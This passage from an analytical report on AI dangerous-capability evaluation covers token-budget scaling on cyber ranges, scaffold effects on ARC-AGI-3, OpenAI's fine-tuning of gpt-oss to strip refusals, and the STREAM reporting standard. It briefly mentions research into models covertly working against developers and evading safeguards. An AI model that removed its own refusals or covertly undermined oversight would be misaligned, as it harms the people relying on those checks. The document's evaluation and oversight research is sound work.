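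Buying a scaffold loses some of the benefit of a contest, because the scaffold's developer can't see how the new model fails and adjust the scaffold in response. A small group of vetted contestants with access to the model could do this, but the model's developer would have to trust them, and a small group is less likely to include someone with an unexpected idea.

Open contests would be even harder to run in biology. Capture-the-flag challenges suit them because a computer can check the answer and the answer is harmless. *AgentLSD* (2026) points out that this artificiality also makes the challenges an imperfect model of real security work. In biology, a contest for the most complete answer to a hazardous question would reward entrants for producing dangerous information, and publishing their logs, as 0ca did, would spread it. Organisers could use harmless stand-in tasks, but they would need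 separate evidence that success on those tasks predicts the ability they are worried about.

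## How token budgets and scaffolds change the reported score

CAI did better in contests once it ran for longer, but its developers had also rebuilt it between contests, so the results can't show how much the extra time helped. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this more directly in two 2026 studies by giving models much larger token budgets than usual and recording how many tokens each success took.

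### Cyber tasks with 50 million tokens

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports experiments AISI ran with Irregular, an AI security company. Each organisation tested models from November 2025 and earlier on part of its own private set of cyber tasks. AISI gave the models ten attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, or steps, per attempt. Both used compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the older parts of a long session with a summary so that the model can keep working.

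In AISI's tests, success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. About 8% of the tasks took between 10 and 50 million tokens to solve, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have counted them as failures. Older models also gained from larger budgets, but newer models gained more and were still improving at the largest budgets.

Small token caps used to affect scores less, because earlier models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI thinks this stopped being true of cyber tasks around November 2025. In its hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a difference that could be enough to cross a capability threshold. AISI also warns that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely,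 and that METR's results suggest some software tasks may not show the same steady gains.

### Seven benchmarks

AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the work beyond cyber tasks, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) gives the details. The researchers ran six models, from Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five public benchmarks. Every model used the same simple scaffold and could submit any number of answers. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. The researchers also reused AISI's cyber data, which had five attempts per task and larger budgets.

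The gain in the table is the average rise in score, in percentage points, from the top of the usual budget range to the largest budget tested.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain | Models still improving at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI capture-the-flag | 71 | 10 | – | 50M | – | All 10 |
| The Last Ones (network attack) | 1 | 5 | – | 100M | – | 3 of 5 |
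| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 6 | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | All 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 100 | 6 | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 | Some |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 6 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | Some |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 6 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | Some |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 6 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | None |

McFadyen and colleagues count a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens when they stopped testing. By this measure, every model was still improving on TerminalBench, although the average gain was only 1.3 points because the budget grew by only about a third. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Reports of gains from extra tokens therefore need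 to state both the starting and final budgets.

### How to read the curve

To draw a curve of success against budget, an evaluator runs every attempt up to the largest budget and records how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. The curve's height at 5 million tokens is the share of attempts that succeeded within that budget. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so the steady gain per doubling that AISI found appears as a straight line.

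This kind of curve can't fall, because a task still counts as solved if the model later changes a correct answer. The curve can therefore overstate the performance of a model that replaces right answers with wrong ones. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The problem is smaller for hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an attempt worked.

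Suppose an evaluator gives two models the twenty invented practice programs, and the developer's threshold is again 15.

| Tokens per attempt | Programs solved by model A | Programs solved by model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6 | 6 |
| 4 million | 7 | 8 |
| 16 million | 7 | 10 |
| 64 million | 7 | 12 |

With 1 million tokens the models tie, and an evaluator who stopped there would report the same null result for both. With 64 million, both are still below the threshold of 15 programs, but their results now suggest different outcomes at larger budgets. Model A gained nothing from the last sixteenfold increase, so there is little reason to expect another to take it to 15. Model B gained one program with each doubling. If that continued, it would reach 15 after three more doublings, at 512 million tokens.

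AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At those prices, a 512-million-token attempt would cost roughly $100 to $600, which many attackers could afford. The trend might not continue, because the remaining programs may be much harder. But the evaluator has no evidence that it stops below 15, and can say only that model B did not reach the threshold with 64 million tokens.

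A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but only for the way the evaluator spent the tokens. On HealthBench, all six curves flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens, and the models stopped producing new answers long before they ran out of tokens. The researchers ended a run when a second model judged that at least three consecutive answers were equivalent. This rule ended at least 99.5% of the HealthBench runs, so hardly any came close to using 10 million tokens.

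McFadyen and colleagues also divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts. On HealthBench, where they counted an answer as a success if it scored above a fixed cut-off, this raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. The higher figure applies only if somebody can recognise the best of the ten answers. Even so, the flat curve meant that letting one attempt continue was a poor way to use extra computing power, not that the extra power was useless.

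On other tasks, splitting the budget can hurt. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with a single long one, presumably because the short attempts ended before the model had made enough progress. An evaluator who sees a flat curve should therefore try dividing the budget differently, and probably try a different scaffold, before treating the result as a limit of the model.

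### The measured pace of progress

A cap can also make progress look slower than it is, even when it applies equally to both models being compared. Suppose an older model can reliably do one-hour tasks with a small budget and two-hour tasks with a large one. A newer model, released six months later, can do two-hour tasks with the small budget and eight-hour tasks with the large one. The doubling time for task length is then six months with the small budget and three months with the large one.

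This happens partly because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve a task against the time the task takes a skilled person, using its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks. In the fitted trend, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Tasks vary a lot around that trend, but a fixed token cap will tend to cut off the longest tasks first, and newer models have the most to gain on those tasks.

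AISI measures progress with an 80% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend in this horizon was about 60% steeper with the larger cap. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that was the rate with the small cap, a trend 60% steeper would mean doubling about every 2.9 months.

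The 14-hour figure is probably imprecise, because models with a large token budget solve most of AISI's tasks and leave few hard ones to estimate the horizon from.

 

The effect also varies by subject. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI-risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that the largest useful token budget has grown over time but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. McFadyen and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Newer models gained much more than older ones from each tenfold increase in tokens on capture-the-flag tasks, but a model's age made almost no difference to that gain on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

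### Budget, version and attempts on the cyber ranges

A cyber range is a practice network on which an agent carries out a multi-step attack. AISI's ranges are small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to the network, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. The Last Ones, one of these ranges, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

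AISI reported in May 2026 that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so AISI would have recorded no completions with a cap of 10 million.

The model version also affected the results. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had never completed it, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A reader who knows only that the model was "Claude Mythos Preview" can't tell which result applies.

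Ten attempts is also a small sample. If a model's true success rate is 30%, an evaluator has a 34% chance of seeing no success in three attempts, and still a 3% chance in ten. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. Two models with the same true rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so these results are weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better at the task.

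### ARC Prize's two scores for one model

Changing the scaffold can matter as much as changing the budget. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests general reasoning, provided an unusually clean example in September 2026 by running the same model with two scaffolds on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark is unrelated to dangerous capabilities and consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions. It scores a model by comparing the number of actions the model needs with the number people needed.

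The Standard scaffold works the same way for every company's models. A model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer built for managing long sessions. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs at different settings for how much the model reasons. The costs here are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

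| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. Changing the scaffold changed the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by about 80 at low effort. A larger budget can't explain the gap, because the Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every setting. In those runs, the model no longer had to work out the game again after each move.

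OpenAI had complained about the official scaffold in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When they retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. They argue that evaluators should use these settings because OpenAI's own products do.

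OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's later runs support OpenAI's claim that the scaffold was lowering its models' scores. But ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping the Standard scaffold. It wants to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and it believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down. Outsiders also can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

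The labels matter because many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage made this mistake. The fair comparison uses Astra's Standard-scaffold score of 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

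The Standard score is better for ranking models, but the higher score would matter more in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because an attacker who pays for access to a model can normally use the developer's features too. An evaluator who tested only with the Standard scaffold would have a correct score for that set-up but a poor estimate of what users could get from the model.

### What evaluators should disclose

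To interpret a null result, a reader needs at least the following information:

- the token budget per attempt, and whether it includes the text the model reads and its private reasoning as well as its answers;
- the number of attempts at each task, how the evaluator combined them, and what feedback the model received;
- the versions of the model and the scaffold, including how the scaffold handles long sessions;
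- the cost per attempt and in total;
- the success rate at several budgets, and whether it was still rising at the largest one.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) proposes also reporting the rule for stopping a run and the method for estimating uncertainty. The HealthBench runs show why the stopping rule matters, since a reader who saw only the 10-million-token cap would greatly overestimate how many tokens the models used.

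Most published results fall well short of this. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources, including papers, model reports and leaderboards, that reported scores on the benchmarks in their study. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 56% did not give the number of attempts per task, and 93% gave no cost limit. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, which likewise found that papers on well-known agent benchmarks disclosed almost nothing about cost.

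### Can evaluators afford it?

Plotting a curve of score against token budget doesn't require a separate experiment for each budget. One set of runs at the largest budget also gives the results at all the smaller ones, because the evaluator can see how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues also reused their long runs to estimate what several shorter attempts would have achieved. Reusing runs works less well if the evaluator tells the model its budget, since a smaller stated budget might change how the model works. Comparing scaffolds or reasoning settings still requires new runs.

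The largest budget is still expensive, but it would use only a small fraction of the $2 million that METR had set as a ceiling for a whole evaluation in 2024. At AISI's average of $10 per run, ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $7,100. The cost grows quickly for longer tasks, and AISI mentions a software benchmark on which one model used up to a billion tokens. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, each gain costs twice as much as the last.

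Evaluators can save money by repeating tasks fewer times. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a free tool that stops repeating a task once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the estimates. The tool doesn't shorten individual runs. It also needs more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, so the savings will probably be smaller in a search for rare dangerous successes.

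Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This tends to fall as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and then to rise as attempts that won't succeed use more tokens. AISI recommends using the budget at the lowest point as a guide to how much to spend. That budget is good for estimating what a typical success would cost an attacker, but it may miss dangerous abilities, because the hardest tasks may need a much larger one.

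With the same money, an attacker can also spend far more per attempt than an evaluator. The evaluator has to pay for many tasks and many repeats, while the attacker may care about only one target and can stop at the first success. As prices fall, more people will be able to afford large token budgets.

AISI is trying to forecast results at high token budgets from runs at lower ones, and to define the smallest budget that is informative for a given test. Until such forecasts are reliable, some evaluators will have to stop while the score is still rising. They can still report the largest budget they tested and how fast the score was rising at that point. For model B, they would report that it solved 12 of 20 programs at 64 million tokens and was solving one more with each doubling of the budget, rather than just that it scored below 15.

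## METR's review of OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss

Some elicitation costs too much for an outside team to repeat. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and train further. Before the release, the company fine-tuned the larger model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. At OpenAI's request, METR and two other outside reviewers critiqued its methods without running the experiments themselves.

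### The question and OpenAI's answer

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b past OpenAI's High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. To reach High in biology, a model has to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A mistake would be hard to undo because, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains, the company can't revoke access to an open-weight model or add safeguards after release.

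*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's experiments. The researchers assumed an attacker who has technical skill, good training infrastructure, data from the relevant field and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They then trained it further in biology, using a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using practice hacking challenges.

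OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, an earlier model it had already judged to be below High. If gpt-oss was weaker, OpenAI could argue that it was below High too.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (mistakes in published lab protocols) | 54% | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench (mistakes in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | Below | Below |
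| Tacit knowledge (hands-on know-how) | 80% | Below | 1 point above |
| Long-form biology questions | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Professional hacking challenges | – | – | 3 points below |
| Cyber ranges, without hints | – | – | Both 0% |

Wallace and colleagues reported the one-point lead on tacit knowledge after testing a near-final version of gpt-oss. In the model card, which covers the release version, o3 is ahead on that test as well. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area.

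OpenAI also asked whether the release would give attackers more than existing open-weight models already did. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models scored at or near the level gpt-oss reached before malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. Underestimating them would make gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, which would work against OpenAI's case for releasing it.

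### How far the elicitation went

In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from browsing. Neither helped much in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the cyber tasks, and the fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its runs. The fine-tuned model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. Other training and scaffolding methods added at most four percentage points.

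Wallace and colleagues also estimated how much repeated attempts would help an attacker. Because one model's attempts tend to fail in similar ways, they replaced k, the number of attempts, with k^α in the usual pass@k formula. This gives a success rate of 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α), where p is the success rate of a single attempt. If α is below 1, each extra attempt adds less than an independent one would. They estimated from the curve fitted to their scores that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. They thought this might be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter one trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

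Agents failed many of the cyber tests for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as misjudging time limits, struggling with their tools, abandoning promising approaches, or giving up and guessing. Wallace and colleagues considered these general weaknesses that further cyber training was unlikely to fix. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, however, at least some of the early guesses would count as spurious failures, and a better scaffold might have prevented them. The researchers acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple, that their training sets were small, and that a model might gain more from further training on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out.

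In its model card, OpenAI describes the biology tests as "maximum elicitation conditions designed to test the upper-bound capabilities of the model". It says the hacking scores are likely lower bounds, and the same caution applies to the biology scores.

### Why outsiders did not repeat the work

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company chose to have its methods reviewed because few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise for this kind of fine-tuning. The cost supports that explanation, since METR had hoped in 2024 to keep a whole evaluation below $2 million, and the imagined attacker's computing alone could cost more than that. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough money could try to beat OpenAI's result, but a better result could no longer stop the release.

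OpenAI did arrange a cheaper, partial check by having SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, help test the model that OpenAI had fine-tuned. On four sets of biology questions, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight rival, with browsing. Tests like these can confirm how capable the fine-tuned model was, but not whether better fine-tuning would have made it more capable.

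### What the reviewers saw and what they could publish

The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has co-written papers on AI agents that exploit software flaws. OpenAI gave them an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from o4-mini, another OpenAI model given the same kind of fine-tuning. It also held a one-hour question session. METR lists no gpt-oss transcripts among the materials it received, so the reviewers based their advice on how the method had worked on a different model.

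OpenAI also set the scope. A recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, improve the elicitation or add tests, and be feasible within 14 business days with obtainable data, which ruled out slow work such as a long laboratory study. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI did not ask what a better-funded group could do, so the review did not cover, for example, a biology start-up heavily retraining the model and publishing the result for others to build on.

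METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It published the account on October 23rd, 2025, eleven weeks after the release of gpt-oss. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove one passage, which compared the published paper with the earlier draft. OpenAI considers the contents of such drafts confidential.

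These terms are similar to those in the contract excerpts that OpenAI published a month later. Under one excerpt, an assessor needs written approval before publishing, and the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement are confidential. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results.

Confidentiality can also limit checking inside the reviewing organisation. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, the strictest of which keeps information from most METR staff.

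### The 17 recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. The table gives its own count of how many OpenAI implemented.

| Type | Urgent | All |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | – | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI was much more willing to improve its elicitation than to add tests. Its responses to the six urgent recommendations were:

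- **Check ProtocolQA for faults.** An earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models.
- **Train on material closer to ProtocolQA.** OpenAI added practice at spotting mistakes in lab protocols. The model still fell short of the experts.
- **Plot scores against computing power at test time.** METR credits OpenAI with plots for one biology test, although the paper also has curves for the hacking challenges.
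- **State what resources the attacker has.** OpenAI added its assumptions about computing, expertise and data to the paper.
- **Separate refusals from lack of ability.** OpenAI published scores for a version trained only to stop refusing.
- **Publish clear criteria for High.** METR considers this only partially addressed.

The plots are narrower in scope than the UK institute's token-budget curves. In the biology plot, several copies of the model answer a multiple-choice question, and the most common answer is used. Adding copies did not help, but the plot doesn't show whether a longer attempt by one copy would have.

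METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as incorporated, but the table adds up to eight. The difference is probably the recommendation about criteria. OpenAI's model card lists it as implemented, while METR gives it no credit in the table because OpenAI only partially addressed it.

METR may also have misread the model card, which it cites for the figure of nine. In the card, OpenAI reports that it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including nine of the 12 they had marked urgent, but it gives no separate count for METR. These totals are also hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22, the other reviewers made only five, yet six of the urgent ones would have to be theirs. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations.

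The card explains why OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations, none of which were among METR's six. One was that every evaluation use a scaffold that picks the best of several candidate answers. OpenAI had tried this in some evaluations and expected little from doing it in all of them. There is no public list of the other eight recommendations that OpenAI did not act on, so outsiders can't judge whether any of them would have raised the score.

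### The criteria OpenAI did not publish

The dispute over criteria matters because, according to METR, ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. METR asked OpenAI to explain why the test belonged in the assessment and what would make a model High. OpenAI answered the first question by saying that ProtocolQA measures the ability to detect errors, which its other tests could not measure.

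On the second recommendation, OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that also considers threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. The passage that OpenAI had METR remove came from METR's discussion of this recommendation.

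Some cut-offs for individual tests are public. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4% as an indicative threshold. On the tacit-knowledge test, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, but none beat the 80% that the experts' most common answers would have scored. A reader can't tell which of these two scores is the cut-off, or how many tests a model would have to pass. ProtocolQA's 54% is also labelled inconsistently, as the consensus score in the model card and as the 80th percentile by Wallace and colleagues.

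An outsider who accepts all of OpenAI's scores therefore still cannot check the conclusion. If thresholds are secret, outsiders also cannot confirm that a developer set them before it saw the results. As a compromise, METR suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly but share them with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them.

### Reviewing compared with re-running

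A re-run can disprove a null result. Google raised GPT-4 Turbo from near zero to a perfect score on Meta's buffer overflow tests, which settled whether Meta's prompt was good enough. METR could point out data or methods that OpenAI had not tried, but only OpenAI could test whether they raised the score.

Reviewers also have to rely on the developer's account of its own work. If OpenAI had chosen poor settings for the fine-tuning, the transcripts would show a weak model, but probably not why it was weak. In response to one recommendation, OpenAI checked its settings with its own researchers and changed some where necessary. Outsiders had to trust that the new settings were good, whereas a team running its own training could have tried others.

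A review has some advantages over a re-run. Most re-runs come after the original evaluator has published, but METR gave its advice early enough to change the data and tests that OpenAI used on gpt-oss. Reviewers can also question how a developer gets from scores to a decision, whereas extra runs would not have revealed OpenAI's criteria for High.

A review that finds few problems is weaker evidence that the score is hard to raise than a re-run that fails to raise it, because the reviewers may have lacked time or information. With a re-run, a second team that may have tried different things has also failed to get a higher score. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, evaluators should declare that another team is unlikely to improve greatly on the score. METR did not declare this in its review of OpenAI's tests.

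### Later reviews of Anthropic's evidence

Some later reviewers have had better access. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic, it received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees.

In 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Anthropic asked its staff to predict what further elicitation would achieve instead of measuring it.

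METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises this evidence. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50%", so the risk could have been substantial even if everyone had chosen that answer. Anthropic followed up with all five people who first gave a more worrying answer, but one never directly answered the question. METR especially doubted that staff could judge the upper bounds of elicitation for models they had not used much.

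METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, including its own evaluations and the months the model had spent in public use. A reviewer can therefore find a null result poorly supported without finding it wrong. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions. It had also let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR's *Updates* lists two more reviews, published in October and November 2026, of sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

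### What embedded evaluators can inspect

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could read internal records and question staff over months, whereas the gpt-oss reviewers had a draft paper and a one-hour meeting.

The companies were slower to agree on what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on October 5th. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

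Anthropic eventually gave METR fairly generous terms. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. This access should let METR examine the records behind a capability evaluation. To repeat an experiment like the gpt-oss fine-tuning, METR would also need permission to train models and a great deal of computing power.

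SecureBio's work is closer to the gpt-oss review, but its rights are much weaker. It is examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Its scope is narrow, and it needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding these rights afterwards.

These arrangements are voluntary, unlike a statutory audit, and the developers choose their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its embedded evaluators, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a laboratory should do this work.

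OpenAI signed its first agreements on November 16th, with METR and three other organisations. The agreements focus on whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch the misbehaviour. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. It may run elicitation experiments to draw out misbehaviour, rather than dangerous skills. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

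In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of employee-level access. He also notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. None of the four therefore appears to address METR's 2025 question about how OpenAI decides that a model has reached High.

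## The STREAM reporting standard and what model reports disclose

METR can now read many of Anthropic's internal records, but most people who want to know how a developer tested a model have only the model report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what that report should contain. It came out in August 2025, the same month as gpt-oss.

Seven of STREAM's eight authors work at METR, SecureBio, Stanford University or GovAI, a research group on AI governance, and the eighth is independent. They started from a checklist that one of them had written for judging reports of tests on weapons-related capabilities. They expanded it and collected comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They also had five people use a late draft to grade two model reports, to see whether the grades agreed.

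STREAM covers benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of test questions or tasks, in chemistry and biology. It does not fully cover red teaming or human uplift studies, though its authors think that extending it to cybersecurity would be fairly easy. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat the test relates to; a sample question |
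| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions; who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards and the elicitation methods |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; margins of error |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well human experts did, or another comparison |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | The conclusion, and what would have changed it |

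A report earns half a point on each criterion for meeting the minimum requirements and a full point for also meeting the further ones. Only information in the model report counts, so a developer gets no credit for details published elsewhere. McCaslin and colleagues think a report that falls short of full marks on any criterion gives outsiders too little information to scrutinise the tests.

The grade measures only disclosure. A developer could run a poor test, describe it completely and get full marks, but readers could then at least see that the test was poor.

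### What a developer must say about elicitation

Two of the three elicitation criteria concern the state of the model. The developer must say which versions it tested and whether any was identical to the released one. It must also say which safeguards were on and whether anyone tried to bypass them. For full credit, it must also report how much effort went into bypassing them, for example in hours, and how much refusals affected the results.

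The third criterion covers methods. As a minimum, the developer lists the ones it used in each evaluation:

- how it prompted the model;
- how it sampled answers, for example by taking the best of several;
- whether the model had tools or a scaffold;
- any fine-tuning.

For agents, the developer also describes the scaffold or how they built it, and at least outlines the tools and the test environment. If the scaffold is public, its name is enough.

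For full credit, the developer must describe the fine-tuning data and how it designed the prompts, with examples if possible. It must also give the limits on time or tokens, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Settings that apply to every test need to appear only once.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model solved 12 of the 20 invented practice programs. The evaluator could meet the minimum by writing that the model had a command line, a note-keeping scaffold, a prompt telling it to check for common flaws, ten attempts per program and no fine-tuning. A reader would still not know whether each attempt had stopped at 1 million tokens or 50 million, which the evaluator would have to report for full credit.

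McCaslin and colleagues ask for so much detail about elicitation because it can change a score greatly and outsiders can rarely verify that a developer drew out everything the model could do. Readers need to be told more than that the developer did "custom fine-tuning" to judge whether the work followed good practice and matched the skill of the relevant attackers.

The criterion covers elicitation methods better than elicitation effort. STREAM's model answer describes six full-time researchers working for eight weeks and a search through transcripts for spurious failures, which is METR's procedure, but the criterion requires neither. A developer could get full credit without saying how many people worked on the elicitation or for how long, which techniques failed to help, or whether the score was still rising at the largest token budget.

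Another criterion partly fills this gap by requiring the developer to report how the score changed under other major conditions, such as different tools or safeguards, or to state that it did not test any. Changing how answers are sampled usually doesn't count as a major condition. A developer that tested no other conditions can still get full credit if it explains why, so a reader may get an explanation instead of evidence about how sensitive the score was.

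### Criteria that bear on a null result

Under one of STREAM's threat-relevance criteria, the developer says whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model lacks a capability. For full credit, the developer also gives the score range that would count and says whether it chose that range before running the test. In STREAM's invented example, a score below 60% on multiple-choice questions would rule out expert-level help with laboratory problems, because the questions are probably much easier than helping with real experiments, and a model that fails the easier task should fail the harder one too.

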